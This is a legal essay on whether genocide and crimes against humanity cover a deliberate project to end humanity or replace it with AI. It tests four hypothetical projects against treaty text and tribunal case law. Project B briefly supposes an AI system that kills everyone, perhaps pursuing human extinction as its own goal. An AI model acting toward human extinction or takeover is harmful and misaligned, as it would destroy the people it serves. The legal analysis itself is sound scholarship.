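# Legal categories for deliberately ending humanity: genocide, crimes against humanity and omnicide

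## The legal question and four projects to test against the law

Under international criminal law, courts try individuals for a short list of grave crimes, two of which concern the destruction of human beings on a large scale. Genocide is, roughly, an attack on a national, ethnic, racial or religious group aimed at destroying it. Crimes against humanity are murder, extermination and similar acts within a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. States settled the definition of genocide in 1948 and the most detailed definition of crimes against humanity in 1998, both times mainly with governments that massacre or persecute part of a population in mind. No treaty contains a specific crime of ending the human species, which some writers call omnicide. It is therefore uncertain whether the existing crimes would cover someone who set out to end humanity or replace it with artificial intelligence.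 The answer depends on who acted, what they wanted, what they knew and whether anybody died.

Some people favour AI as humanity's successor. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argued that once artificial creatures can live significantly better lives than humans, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and give them the resources. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on how machines learn from reward, said in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2025), that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable, and encouraged people to think positively about it. Neither proposes killing anyone. Shiller rules out force and suicide, and Sutton wants change to be voluntary. According to Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026), people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended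 a New York symposium on building a "Worthy Successor". Attendance is weak evidence of agreement, and one speaker came to argue the other side. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in remarks that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces, said that the believers are few but hold influential positions.

### Lemkin's groups and Lauterpacht's individuals

Genocide and crimes against humanity entered modern law at almost the same time, through two lawyers who disagreed about whom the law should protect. Raphael Lemkin (1900–1959), a Polish Jew who escaped Poland in 1939 and lost forty-nine relatives in the Holocaust, coined the word genocide in his book *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944). He combined the Greek *genos* (race or clan) with a Latin ending for killing. His evidence was a collection of Nazi decrees he had carried in suitcases from Europe to the United States. O'Brien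 recounts in *Reading Lemkin Today* (2025) that Lemkin found in them a coordinated plan against the foundations of national life, carried out through annexation and settlement, attacks on the intelligentsia, book burning, economic ruin and racial discrimination in food rations. Lemkin discusses mass killing only towards the end of his chapter on genocide. He saw the group as the target and believed that people suffered because they belonged to it.

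Hersch Lauterpacht (1897–1960) came from a Jewish family near Lviv and became a leading international lawyer at Cambridge. He wanted the law to protect each person regardless of group. He considered the mass extermination of civilians a crime against humanity, a term the Allies had used in 1915 for the Ottoman killing of Armenians. He never explained why he rejected genocide as a separate crime. Philippe Sands, whose history of the two men O'Brien follows, concludes that Lauterpacht feared a law built around groups would strengthen the tribalism behind the killing.

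Lauterpacht's view prevailed at first. He wrote parts of the British prosecutor's main statements at Nuremberg, where the Allies tried the surviving Nazi leaders, and the tribunal's statute included crimes against humanity and left out genocide. But in December 1946 the United Nations General Assembly recognized genocide as an international crime in Resolution 96(I). Schabas's standard treatise, *Genocide in International Law* (third edition), quotes the resolution's description of genocide as a denial of the right of existence of whole human groups, "as homicide is the denial of the right to live of individual human ...". In 1948 the Assembly approved the *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, usually called the Genocide Convention. The next day it adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which listed individual rights in full but provided no means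 of enforcing them.

Deliberately ending humanity does not fit neatly within either Lemkin's idea of genocide or Lauterpacht's idea of crimes against humanity. Lemkin was thinking of people who destroy other groups but mean their own to survive, and Lauterpacht was thinking of individuals at the mercy of a state. Killing everyone would destroy every group and every individual, but the killers may not care about any group and may have no state behind them.

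### The two definitions

By April 2026, 154 states had ratified the Genocide Convention, according to the Guide to Humanitarian Law that Médecins Sans Frontières publishes. Under its Article II, genocide is any of five acts "committed with intent to destroy, in whole or in part" one of four kinds of group, "national, ethnical, racial or religious", with the further condition that the perpetrator targets the group "as such". The acts are:

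- (a) "killing members of the group";
- (b) "causing serious bodily or mental harm" to members;
- (c) deliberately imposing on the group "conditions of life calculated to bring about its physical destruction", whether total or partial;
- (d) "imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group", an act that requires no death;
- (e) "forcibly transferring children of the group to another group".

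The words "as such" mean that the perpetrator must target people because they belong to the group. A murderer whose victims all happen to be Belgian has not targeted Belgians as such.

States copied this definition almost unchanged into Article 6 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC). Article 7, on crimes against humanity, instead starts from eleven kinds of act, among them murder, extermination, enslavement, torture, persecution and "other inhumane acts of a similar character". Any of these becomes a crime against humanity when a person commits it as part of a "widespread or systematic attack directed against any civilian population" and knows of the attack. An attack here means a course of conduct that involves many such acts and follows a state's or organization's policy. Extermination includes cutting people off from food or medicine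 in order to destroy part of a population.

The victims of murder or extermination under Article 7 don't need to have anything in common except being civilians. Persecution and apartheid depend on group identity, but most of the crimes listed there follow Lauterpacht's idea of protecting people as individuals.

Under either article, a prosecutor has to prove what the accused did and the state of mind in which they did it. Lawyers call this state of mind the mental element. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires the accused to have acted with intent and knowledge, unless another provision sets a different rule. A person intends their conduct if they mean to engage in it, and intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

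Suppose a man poisons a city's reservoir to bankrupt the water company. He doesn't want to kill the residents, but he knows that some will drink the water and die. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, that knowledge means he intends their deaths. Genocide also requires specific intent, or *dolus specialis*, which is the aim of destroying a protected group as such. Judges and scholars disagree about whether knowledge can ever substitute for that aim, and much of the case against an indifferent AI developer would depend on the answer.

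### Persons, states and two courts in The Hague

The same events can make both a person and a state liable. Individual criminal responsibility is the liability of a person, whom a court can try and imprison. State responsibility is a state's liability for breaking international law, which leads to orders and reparation. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a finding against a person does not affect the state's responsibility.

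The ICC is a permanent court, operating since 2002, that can try people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It acts only where national courts are not genuinely dealing with the case, and its jurisdiction over the nationals and territory of non-member states is limited. Article 25 confines it to "natural persons", meaning human beings, so it could try a company's directors but not the company itself or an AI system. Article 27 applies the same rules to heads of state and members of parliament as to anyone else.

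The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the United Nations' court for disputes between states, and it also gives advisory opinions on legal questions. Article IX of the Genocide Convention lets one party to the treaty take another to the ICJ over how the treaty is applied, including a claim that the other state is itself responsible for genocide. Final judgments are slow, but the judges can order provisional measures long before they decide whether genocide has taken place.

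Both kinds of court have ruled on the 1995 massacre of Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. Bosnia had already sued Serbia at the ICJ in 1993, and the court ruled in 2007. A temporary United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried individuals, and in 2017 it convicted the Bosnian Serb commander Ratko Mladić of genocide at Srebrenica. That tribunal and its counterpart for Rwanda produced much of the case law on what genocide requires, and the ICC's judges draw on it.

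No treaty in force gives the ICJ jurisdiction over crimes against humanity as Article IX of the Genocide Convention does for genocide. As Schabas notes, though, the ICJ's statute recognizes custom and general principles as sources of law alongside treaties, and two states that have both accepted the court's general jurisdiction could litigate over such crimes. O'Brien's claim that the ICJ cannot try them because it exists to decide cases under treaties is therefore too simple. But most pairs of states have not accepted that jurisdiction, which helps to explain why governments frame their complaints as genocide when they want a judge to hear them.

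### No crime without prior law

A judge can't convict someone of trying to end humanity, however terrible the act, unless it fits an existing crime. Under the principle of legality (*nullum crimen sine lege*), nobody is guilty of a crime unless the law already made their conduct criminal when they acted. Article 22 of the Rome Statute applies this principle through three rules for the ICC's judges. They may convict only for conduct that was a crime within the court's jurisdiction at the time. They must read the definition of the crime strictly and may not extend it by analogy. Where the definition is ambiguous, they must choose the reading that favours the accused.

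Under the ban on analogy, a court can convict only if the words of a crime's definition already cover the act. This rules out what is probably the most natural argument in this area, that a law against killing one people must also cover killing all of humanity because that is worse. The argument is hard to dispute morally, but the accused is entitled to the definition that states adopted, even if they would have adopted a broader one with this case in mind. States could not fix a gap afterwards either, because a new crime would apply only to conduct after it took effect.

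The principle has limits, though. Article 22(3) leaves open whether conduct is criminal under international law apart from the Rome Statute. Article 22 also governs only criminal trials at the ICC, so it does not bind the ICJ when two states argue about what the Genocide Convention means. Mass killing that fell outside the international definitions would still be unlawful, since murder is a crime under national law everywhere. But it would not be an international crime, so the courts and the duties on states that come with one would not apply.

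### Projects A to D

The four cases below are imaginary. They differ in the facts that determine whether each legal definition applies. Whether anyone could carry them out is a separate question.

Project A is run by a private group with no government behind it. Its members try to kill every human being, themselves included, so that AI systems inherit the world. They intend these deaths and know that every nation and religious community would disappear, but they have not singled out any of them and would describe their target as humanity. Nobody outside the group has consented.

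In Project B, a company builds an AI system that its leaders expect to end humanity, and they have said so to one another in writing. They accept this outcome but do not seek it. They want the system and the money and scientific achievement that come with it, and would choose the same system with everyone left alive if they could. No human orders the killing. The deaths result from what the system does once it is running, and the victims include the company's customers, its staff and billions of people who have never heard of it, none of whom the company has asked for consent.

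In Project C, a wealthy movement persuades or pays people to have no children, while AI systems take over the institutions that the shrinking population can no longer staff. The movement's leaders say openly that they want humanity to end this way. They use no force or deception, and everyone now alive lives out a natural life. Those who take the money have agreed to their own part in the plan, but other people have to live in a society that is being wound down without their agreement. Of the four projects, this is the closest to what Shiller defends, since he suggests that extinction could come about through generational replacement or a gradual decline in numbers.

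Project D has the same facts as Project B, except that a state is in charge. A government puts the plan to a national vote, wins a majority and directs the company to go ahead. Ministers have read the company's forecasts and share its leaders' expectations. The people who would die include those who voted yes, those who voted no, the country's children and everyone in every other country, who had no vote.

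A prosecutor with one of these files would probably start with genocide, and would have to establish whether humanity as a whole is a protected group, whether foreseeing extinction amounts to specific intent, and whether replacement without killing can count as destruction. The prosecutor would then turn to crimes against humanity, examining the elements of extermination and then whose policy lay behind the attack. After that, the prosecutor would need to know which charges are available before anyone has died, which courts could hear them, and whether consent is a defence. Governments and the ICJ would deal with states' obligations towards AI developers on their territory, and with the ICJ's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the closest its judges have come to ruling on a capability that could end the species. Proposals for a new crime of omnicide come last, because the case for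 one depends on how much existing law leaves out.

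## Whether humanity as a whole is a protected group under the Genocide Convention

Humanity is almost certainly not a protected group in its own right, because it is not a national, ethnical, racial or religious group. A prosecutor could more plausibly argue that anyone who kills all human beings also destroys every protected group. Whether that argument works depends mostly on the words "as such" in the definition of genocide, and no court has had to decide the question.

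### How the list came to have four groups

The list of protected groups was wider at the start. *The Crime of Genocide* (1946), the text of UN General Assembly Resolution 96(I), refers to crimes that had destroyed "racial, religious, political and other groups" and declares genocide punishable whether committed on "religious, racial, political or any other grounds". The rest of the resolution suggests that "other groups" does not include humanity as a whole, though the phrase alone might seem to leave room for it. The resolution concerns "entire human groups", in the plural, and one of the harms it lists is the loss "to humanity" of what each group had contributed to culture, which treats humanity as surviving the genocide of one of its groups.

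*UN General Assembly Resolution on Genocide*, an encyclopedia entry, says it remains unclear why states included political groups in the 1946 resolution. Two years later, these groups were the main point of dispute in the Sixth Committee, the Assembly's legal committee, which prepared the final text of the Convention. The United Nations record of the debate shows that Uruguay was among the states that opposed protecting them. Some opponents wanted the Convention to protect only groups with well-established, immutable characteristics. Others feared that it would hinder governments acting against subversive movements at home.

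Twenty-nine delegations at first voted to keep political groups among those the Convention would protect. At a later meeting, the committee reversed that decision by 22 votes to 6, with 12 abstentions. The United States, until then the main supporter of including political groups, had asked for the reversal, and its delegate explained that many states would otherwise reject the treaty. Soon afterwards, in another United Nations record, the American delegation repeated that it had given way to secure unanimous approval. The General Assembly adopted the Convention unanimously on 9 December 1948 in *Prevention and punishment of the crime of genocide* (1948).

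This history makes it hard to read the four groups as examples of a broader category. States considered the words "other groups" and left them out, and they voted on one specific addition and then withdrew it. Their reasons had more to do with ratification than with principle, and Schabas reports that many scholars came to regard the short list as the Convention's main deficiency. Most national laws repeat the Convention's definition, he notes, but a few parliaments have adopted broader ones. France's penal code covers the destruction of any group that the perpetrator identifies by an arbitrary criterion. A French prosecutor could try to argue that being human is such a criterion, though a criterion that excludes nobody hardly identifies a group.

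### Akayesu and the "stable and permanent" group

The most serious judicial attempt to widen the list came in 1998, in the Rwanda tribunal's judgment against Jean-Paul Akayesu, a mayor who became the first person an international court convicted of genocide. The Tutsi were hard to place in any of the four categories. The judges defined an ethnic group as one whose members share a language or culture, but Tutsi and Hutu spoke the same language and had much the same culture and religion. To treat the Tutsi as a protected group, the judges relied partly on the identity cards that recorded each Rwandan's ethnicity. They also concluded from the drafting records that states had meant to protect any "stable and permanent" group, roughly one that people are born into and do not ordinarily leave.

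Humanity would fit the Akayesu reading well, since everyone is born human and nobody can leave the group. Later judges did not adopt that reading. If they had, the remaining question would have been whether a group can include everybody.

They did not adopt it, partly because they soon had a simpler way to cover the Tutsi. In 1999 another chamber of the same tribunal, in the case of Clément Kayishema and Obed Ruzindana, accepted three ways a group could qualify as ethnic. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Genocide* lists them as a common language and culture, the group's own sense of being distinct, and identification by others, including the perpetrators. Under that definition the Tutsi were an ethnic group, which the Convention already protected.

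The Akayesu test also fits the list poorly, because people can change their religion or nationality, which makes two of the four protected kinds of group less permanent than the test suggests. If the drafters had wanted to protect every stable group, they could have written that instead of naming four kinds. Since Akayesu, no international court has convicted anyone of genocide against a fifth kind of group.

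### Groups defined by what they are not

If the species isn't on the list, a prosecutor might describe the victims differently, for instance as everyone who is not part of the project. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) largely ruled this out in 2006, in the case of Milomir Stakić. He had led the Serb authorities in Prijedor, a municipality in north-western Bosnia, during a campaign of killing and expulsion in 1992. Prosecutors wanted to treat his victims as a single group of "non-Serbs", an approach that the trial chamber in the earlier case of Goran Jelisić had accepted.

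The appeals chamber rejected defining the targeted group as "non-Serbs". The judges reasoned that someone who attacks people because they lack a characteristic wants to destroy those individuals, not a particular group with its own identity. They found support in Lemkin's writings and in the 1948 debate about whether to ban "cultural genocide". Supporters of that ban had argued that a government could suppress a group by extinguishing its specific traits, which "non-Serbs" do not have. Judge Shahabuddeen dissented, according to the ICTY summary of the ruling, but the ICJ reached the majority's conclusion the following year in Bosnia's case against Serbia. It held that a protected group must be defined by characteristics its members have, not by ones they lack.

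Because this rule required the judges to consider Bosnian Muslims and Bosnian Croats separately, the prosecution needed evidence that Stakić had targeted the Croats as a group. Attackers had killed Croats in the village of Briševo and destroyed Croat homes and Catholic churches, but the trial judges found the evidence insufficient, and the appeals chamber let that finding stand.

"All humans" is a positive definition because it identifies people by something they have, membership of a species, and Project A's members could easily say who their victims are. A plan to eliminate "everything that is not a machine" would define much the same victims negatively, but a court would probably focus on the people in danger rather than the plan's wording.

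A positive definition is necessary but not sufficient, because the characteristic must be national, ethnical, racial or religious. Humanity has no common nationality, culture or faith. Nor is it a racial group in the legal sense, although people speak of the human race and all humans share hereditary physical traits. The Rwanda tribunal defined a racial group by such traits, but it added that they are often associated with geography, and it plainly meant traits that distinguish some people from others. The drafters of 1948 also wanted groups that could be told apart from other groups. Humanity is distinguishable from chimpanzees or AI systems, but a treaty about "human groups" concerns divisions within the species.

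Perpetrators also cannot make humanity a racial group just by thinking of it as one. Their perceptions count as evidence, but the ICTY noted, citing the Rwandan cases, that "a subjective definition alone is not enough".

### The case for thousands of genocides at once

The strongest argument for coverage applies even if humanity is not itself a protected group. Practically every person belongs to at least one national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and most belong to several. A plan that leaves no human alive would destroy every such group in whole, including the Belgians, the Yazidis and the Maori. A prosecutor could bring a separate charge for each group or base the case on one well-documented group.

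The Stakić ruling leaves room for treating humanity as a collection of protected groups. A United Nations commission of experts had suggested that when killers attack several protected groups, it might be right to consider the victims together as a larger entity. The appeals judges accepted this only if the prosecution proves that each component is a positively defined group that the accused targeted. "All humans" could then be shorthand for a long list of protected groups. The length of the list is not a legal objection, because attacking more groups does not give a defendant immunity.

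The prosecutor can also answer the defence that Project A's real aim is to hand the world to AI. Judges distinguish intent from motive, and a person can intend to destroy a group for reasons unrelated to it. In the most recent judgment on the subject, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice clarified that a perpetrator may act with several compatible intents as long as one of them is genocidal. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic singles out this clarification in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). An intent to hand the world to AI is compatible with an intent to destroy the Belgians.

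Killing every human being also requires killing every Belgian. The deaths of all Belgians are therefore part of what Project A's members are trying to bring about, which makes this a stronger case than one in which a group's destruction is merely a foreseen side effect. Project B raises that difficulty, which the next section discusses.

### What "as such" requires

The reply is that Project A's members intend all these deaths but have not targeted any group "as such". Delegates added the phrase to the definition in October 1948 as a compromise. The draft had listed the motives that make mass killing genocide, and delegates disagreed about whether to list them or leave them implied (United Nations, 1948). Venezuela proposed replacing the list with "as such", and the committee accepted the phrase even though its members had not agreed on what it meant.

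If the words "as such" mean that the killer must act because the victims belong to the group, Project A is clearly outside the definition. The words can also mean that the killer must intend, for whatever reason, to destroy the group itself and not just a number of people in it. The prosecutor has a better chance under this second reading.

Judges have since drawn on both ideas. In 2004 the appeals chamber of the Rwanda tribunal held, in the case of former minister Eliézer Niyitegeka, that the perpetrator must attack the victims because of their membership of the group, though not solely for that reason. It explained that the words separate genocide from mass murder. In 2007 the ICJ treated discriminatory selection as insufficient without an intent to destroy the group. A commentary, as quoted in the notes to the ICTY's Stakić judgment, requires an intent to destroy a group and not individuals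 who are "coincidentally members of a particular group".

If Project A succeeds, every Belgian dies because of the plan, so "coincidentally" isn't quite the right word. But being Belgian plays no part in anyone's death. If Belgium had never existed, the members would have made the same plan and killed the same people. Similarly, a man who burns down a library to destroy every book in it intends to burn the atlases, but it would be odd to say that he attacked atlases as such.

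The way courts prove genocide also favours the defence. To infer intent in the Myanmar case, the International Court of Justice examined discriminatory laws and hate speech against the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim people, the selective targeting of their villages, and the resettlement of other communities on the land. These are all signs that the perpetrators treated one people differently from its neighbours. A prosecutor would find no such signs in Project A's files. The members' own statements would be direct evidence of their intent, which would reduce the need for inference, but they name humanity as the target.

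On balance, the defence has the stronger argument in a criminal court. The tribunals' case law supports it, and the ICC would have to resolve any remaining ambiguity in the accused's favour. This result also fits the philosopher Émile Torres's claim that omnicide is distinct from genocide.

The ICJ would have more freedom in a dispute between states. It could start from the Convention's purpose, which it described in 1951 as safeguarding the existence of certain human groups, and conclude that a plan to destroy all of them defeats that purpose completely. But there is little sign that it would do so. In the second part of the EJIL: Talk! analysis, Milanovic finds that most of what the court wrote in 2026 about the definition of genocide restates orthodox positions.

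### Plans that single out a people

Small changes to Project A can reverse the answer. Suppose its members begin with Iceland because an island is a convenient place to test a pathogen, and they mean to kill everyone there, including tourists. They have chosen their victims by location, so although most of the dead would be Icelanders, the defence could still argue that nobody targeted them as Icelanders. If the plan is instead to kill all Icelanders, including those living in Copenhagen, the members intend to destroy a national group. Their further aim of replacing humanity would be a motive, and it would not matter that Iceland was only a first step.

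The same would be true if they began with a nation whose scientists seemed most likely to stop them, provided they intended to destroy the nation and not just its laboratories. A prosecutor looking for evidence of genocide in Project A should therefore read the plans for its early stages especially carefully.

A plan to kill everyone except one nation is a harder case. National identity decides who lives, which is much closer to what the drafters had in mind. But the victims are defined by their lack of the favoured nationality, as the "non-Serbs" were. Under the Stakić ruling, the prosecution would have to show separately that the perpetrators had targeted each group. It could presumably do this for a people the planners had named and discussed, but might fail for one they had never heard of. This uncomfortable result gives some weight to the dissent.

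Project A's members would also kill themselves, and they belong to many of the groups they would destroy. Whether it matters that the killer belongs to the group came up over Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled from 1975 to 1979, killed about a quarter of the population. Many of the dead were ethnic Khmer, like most of the leadership, and some writers called the killing "auto-genocide". The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law recounts that judges at the special court set up by Cambodia and the United Nations did not endorse this theory. They limited the genocide charges to crimes against two minorities, the Cham, who are Muslim, and the Vietnamese.

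The definition does not require the perpetrator to be an outsider, so the killers' own ethnicity did not in itself rule out genocide. The difficulty was that the Khmer Rouge killed most of their Khmer victims as class enemies, suspected traitors or people who had served the old government, and the list of protected groups does not include political groups. One counterargument was that the regime had set out to destroy part of the Khmer national group. A United Nations group of experts examined the question in 1999, thought the answer depended on difficult points about intent, and left it open.

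Cambodia is probably the closest historical parallel to Project A. The people whom the Khmer Rouge targeted for their ethnicity or religion were legally victims of genocide, but the much larger number killed on other grounds were not. Like the Khmer majority, the people killed by Project A would not legally be victims of genocide.

### "In part" and a project stopped early

If police stopped an attempt to end humanity after it had killed a few thousand people, the small number of deaths would not by itself rule out genocide. The words "in whole or in part" describe what the perpetrator intends to destroy, and the crime is complete once someone commits one of the Convention's five listed acts with that intent. Human Rights Watch's *Genocide (Article 2)*, a digest of the Rwanda tribunal's rulings, includes the holding that genocide does not imply the actual extermination of a whole group.

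A genocide conviction may involve very few victims. In 2021 a Frankfurt court convicted an Islamic State member of genocide for what he had done to a Yazidi girl and her mother. He was not acting for any recognized government. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the conviction in 2023, treating his acts as part of a wider campaign capable of destroying the Yazidis, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

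The part of the group that the perpetrator intends to destroy must be substantial. Judges compare the number of people targeted with the size of the whole group. They also consider whether those people were emblematic of the group or essential to its survival, and how large an area the perpetrator controlled. The ICJ gives priority to substantiality and does not treat the qualitative considerations as sufficient on their own. In the Myanmar case, it found by nine votes to six an intent to destroy a substantial part of the country's Rohingya population. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to the judgment, the judges accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 dead, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh.

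The words "in part" therefore help a prosecutor less than they might seem to when police interrupt a project. If Project A's members release a pathogen in Lisbon and police arrest them after 5,000 deaths, the members still intended to kill all Portuguese people, along with everyone else. The number of deaths doesn't prevent a genocide conviction, but the prosecutor still has to show that the members targeted the Portuguese as such.

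The words "in part" help the prosecution more when the plan was never to kill everyone. A group that wanted to kill nine-tenths of humanity would intend to destroy a substantial part of most nations, though perhaps not of a remote people whom it expected to escape. The words also help when an early stage of a plan targets one people in one region, because the prosecution does not have to prove an intent to destroy that people everywhere. But the part must belong to a protected group. Killing all Icelanders is genocide because Icelanders are a national group, not because they are a part of humanity.

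Project A, as its members describe it, is therefore probably not genocide, but it would be if their files revealed a stage aimed at a particular people. The leaders in Projects B and D have not singled out any group either, and their indifference to the outcome raises a separate problem about intent. The ministers in Project D could not escape liability by pointing out that their own nation would die too. The classification of Project C depends largely on who receives the offers. If the movement paid only members of one ethnic minority to have no children, it would at least have selected a protected group.

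## Whether foreseeing extinction is enough for genocidal intent

Project B's leaders expect their AI system to kill everyone, and they run it anyway, though they would prefer that people survived. Under the reading that international courts generally follow, these leaders lack genocidal intent, because they foresee the destruction of every protected group but do not aim at it. A minority of scholars would accept knowledge in place of aim. But most of them had in mind soldiers and officials taking part in a campaign to destroy a people, and their proposals fit an indifferent company badly. In November 2026 the ICJ found that Myanmar had committed genocide. The court was more flexible than before about the evidence from which judges may infer an aim, but it still required an aim.

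### Purpose, knowledge and risk

Suppose an isolated people of two hundred lives in a forest valley. A rancher leaves poisoned flour near their village because he wants nobody left who could claim the land. He acts with purpose, since he is trying to kill them.

Suppose instead that a power company is building a dam there. Its doctors warn that the workers will bring measles and that practically all the villagers, who have no immunity, will die. The directors would be glad if the doctors were wrong, but they don't expect it. They go ahead knowing that the deaths are practically certain. If the doctors had put the chance of a fatal epidemic at one in ten, the directors would only have been aware of a risk. Many legal systems call it recklessness to take such a risk without good reason.

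The philosopher Antony Duff suggested telling purpose from knowledge by asking whether the person would consider the plan a failure if the harm did not happen. The rancher's plan fails if the villagers survive, while the dam produces the same electricity whether or not the harm happens.

Purpose is also different from motive. The rancher's motive is land, and he may feel no hatred for the villagers, but he intends their deaths because killing them is his chosen means of getting it. An economic motive is therefore a poor defence for anyone who clears land by wiping out the people on it. Brazil blurred this distinction in 1969, when it told the United Nations that killings of Indigenous people on its territory were not genocide, partly because the killers had acted "for exclusively economic reasons", to take the victims' land. The sociologist Leo Kuper quoted the statement in his book *Genocide*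 (1981).

Genocide requires both specific intent to destroy the group and general intent, which is the intent to commit the killing or other listed act. *General Intent in Gambia v. Myanmar* (Haque 2026) discusses the second requirement. The dispute about purpose and knowledge concerns only the specific intent.

### The case for requiring purpose

The leading criminal ruling is the ICTY appeals chamber's July 2001 judgment in the case of Goran Jelisić, who called himself the "Serb Adolf" while he killed prisoners at the Luka camp in northern Bosnia in 1992. He pleaded guilty to war crimes and crimes against humanity but denied genocide. The trial judges acquitted him of genocide because they thought he had picked his victims arbitrarily. The prosecutors appealed, arguing among other things that the trial judges had set the mental requirement too high. The appeals judges held that a perpetrator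 has specific intent if he "seeks to achieve" the destruction of a protected group, even if he also wants money, political advantage or power. They thought the trial judges had assessed the evidence wrongly but declined to order a new trial, and Jelisić's forty-year sentence for the other crimes stood.

The ICJ took much the same view of the definition in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia. It required an intent to destroy the group in addition to the intent behind each killing, and it would not presume this further intent from the killings alone, however many there were.

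The best argument for this reading is the Convention's wording. It requires "intent to destroy" the group, in addition to whatever the perpetrator intends towards individual victims, and "as such" would be an odd way to describe a side effect. A practical argument is that genocide would lose much of its separate meaning if knowledge were enough. A general who bombs a city to win a war, knowing that a substantial part of a nation will die there, may well be guilty of war crimes, but he could then be guilty of genocide too.

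The obvious objection is that a purpose requirement favours defendants who don't care whether the group survives. The dam's directors destroy a people as surely as the rancher does, and their victims lose just as much. Ordinary criminal law often treats such defendants alike. An English jury, for instance, may find that a defendant intended to kill if death was virtually certain and the defendant knew it.

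### The case for accepting knowledge

Alexander Greenawalt made the best-known case for a knowledge-based reading in *Rethinking Genocidal Intent* (1999). He argued that the drafters of the Convention had not settled what they meant by intent, and that lawyers often use the word to include knowledge. The early case law was also less uniform than later judges suggested. In the Akayesu judgment, the Rwanda tribunal required a perpetrator to seek the group's destruction, but elsewhere called him culpable because he "knew or should have known" that his act would destroy the group.

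Greenawalt was mainly worried about people who carry out a genocide without caring about its goal, such as a soldier who shoots because his commander told him to or a militiaman who joins in for the loot. If each can say that he wanted something else, a group might be destroyed with very few people guilty of genocide. Greenawalt therefore proposed to convict anyone who commits a genocidal act in furtherance of a campaign "targeting members of a protected group", knowing that the campaign's "goal or manifest effect" is to destroy that group in whole or in part.

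Defenders of the purpose requirement can answer that the law already allows these people to be charged with aiding and abetting genocide. Radislav Krstić commanded the Bosnian Serb army corps whose men and equipment the killers used at Srebrenica. In 2004 the ICTY's appeals judges found that he had known of his superiors' genocidal intent but had not shared it. They replaced his conviction for genocide with one for aiding and abetting genocide and cut his sentence from 46 years to 35.

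Later defenders of the knowledge-based reading have mostly narrowed it. Claus Kress, a German international lawyer who sat as an ad hoc judge in the Myanmar case, argued in the 2000s that an individual's knowledge can suffice where there is a collective plan to destroy a group. Kai Ambos argued in 2009 that knowledge should be enough for low-level perpetrators, but that those who lead and organize the crime must themselves aim to destroy the group.

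Neither version helps a prosecutor against Project B. The company has no collective aim to destroy anyone, so its leaders have no such plan to know about, and Ambos would require purpose of them because they are leaders. Greenawalt's wording fits better because it covers a campaign whose manifest effect is destruction, even if destruction is not its goal. But the campaign must still target members of a protected group, and the company's leaders release a product that they expect to kill people of every nation and religion, without directing it at any of them. To convict, a court would have to relax the targeting condition as well as the requirement of purpose.

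Aiding and abetting doesn't cover Project B either, because an accomplice must assist a crime that someone else commits. Krstić assisted superiors who had genocidal intent, whereas no human being in Project B has it. The ICC tries only natural persons, and its judges would be very unlikely to treat the AI system as the principal offender in a genocide, even if it turned out to be pursuing human extinction as a goal of its own.

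### How the Myanmar case reached a finding of genocide

Martin (2026) points out in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* that complaints about the high threshold for genocide usually mix three separate questions: how certain the judges must be, what they may infer from a pattern of conduct, and whether intent means purpose or knowledge. *The Gambia v. Myanmar* was mainly about the first two.

The Gambia sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention in 2019 over military "clearance operations" against the Rohingya in northern Rakhine State. In August 2017 an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked police and army posts there, and Myanmar's forces responded across the region. AFP's *Myanmar forces killed 'thousands of Rohingya', says top UN court* (2026) reports the judges' findings that soldiers killed and raped Rohingya, used violence against children and destroyed villages.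 The soldiers partly or wholly destroyed about 392 villages, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. *THE COURT FINALLY SAID THE WORD* (Amos, 2026) also reports the judges' findings about mass executions of men and boys, attacks on people fleeing towards Bangladesh, and the burning of bodies.

On 19 November 2026 the ICJ ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. This was the first time the court had held a state directly responsible for genocide, as Trapp (2026) notes in *The Court Has Now Opened the Door*, an interview with the lawyer Michael Becker. In 2007 the court found only that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish the genocide at Srebrenica. In 2015, when Croatia and Serbia accused each other of genocide, it found none.

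The judges also found that Myanmar had broken its duties to prevent and punish genocide, though they rejected the claim of incitement. They ordered it to investigate suspects, change its laws, let displaced Rohingya return safely, and restore property or pay compensation. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). The IIMM (2026), the United Nations body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar, explains that the proceedings concerned the government's responsibility and not any person's guilt.

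### What counted as proof

The court confirmed at paragraph 80 of the judgment that a finding of genocide requires "fully conclusive" evidence. Milanovic, in EJIL: Talk!, considers this standard for disputes between states indistinguishable in practice from proof beyond reasonable doubt, the usual standard in a criminal trial.

The evidence was harder to assess than in 2007, because the ICJ could not rely on earlier convictions for genocide as it had for Srebrenica. Adnan's *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ*, written before the judgment, describes how the parties disputed the findings of a United Nations fact-finding mission that had worked to a lower standard of proof. Myanmar wanted the judges to give the findings no weight. Milanovic reports that the judges used them with some caution and found the mission's methods rigorous. They gave considerable weight to the reports of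 the IIMM, which collects evidence to the criminal standard.

The judges then had to decide what they could conclude about intent from the proven conduct. The table of contents of the International Court of Justice's judgment groups the relevant factors (paragraphs 390 to 437) under four headings: the general context, the selective targeting of the Rohingya, acts that "violate the foundations" of the group, and the systematic nature and scale of the campaign. The general context included earlier military operations and forcible displacement, as well as discrimination and hate speech. The acts that violated the group's foundations were sexual violence and the targeting of children.

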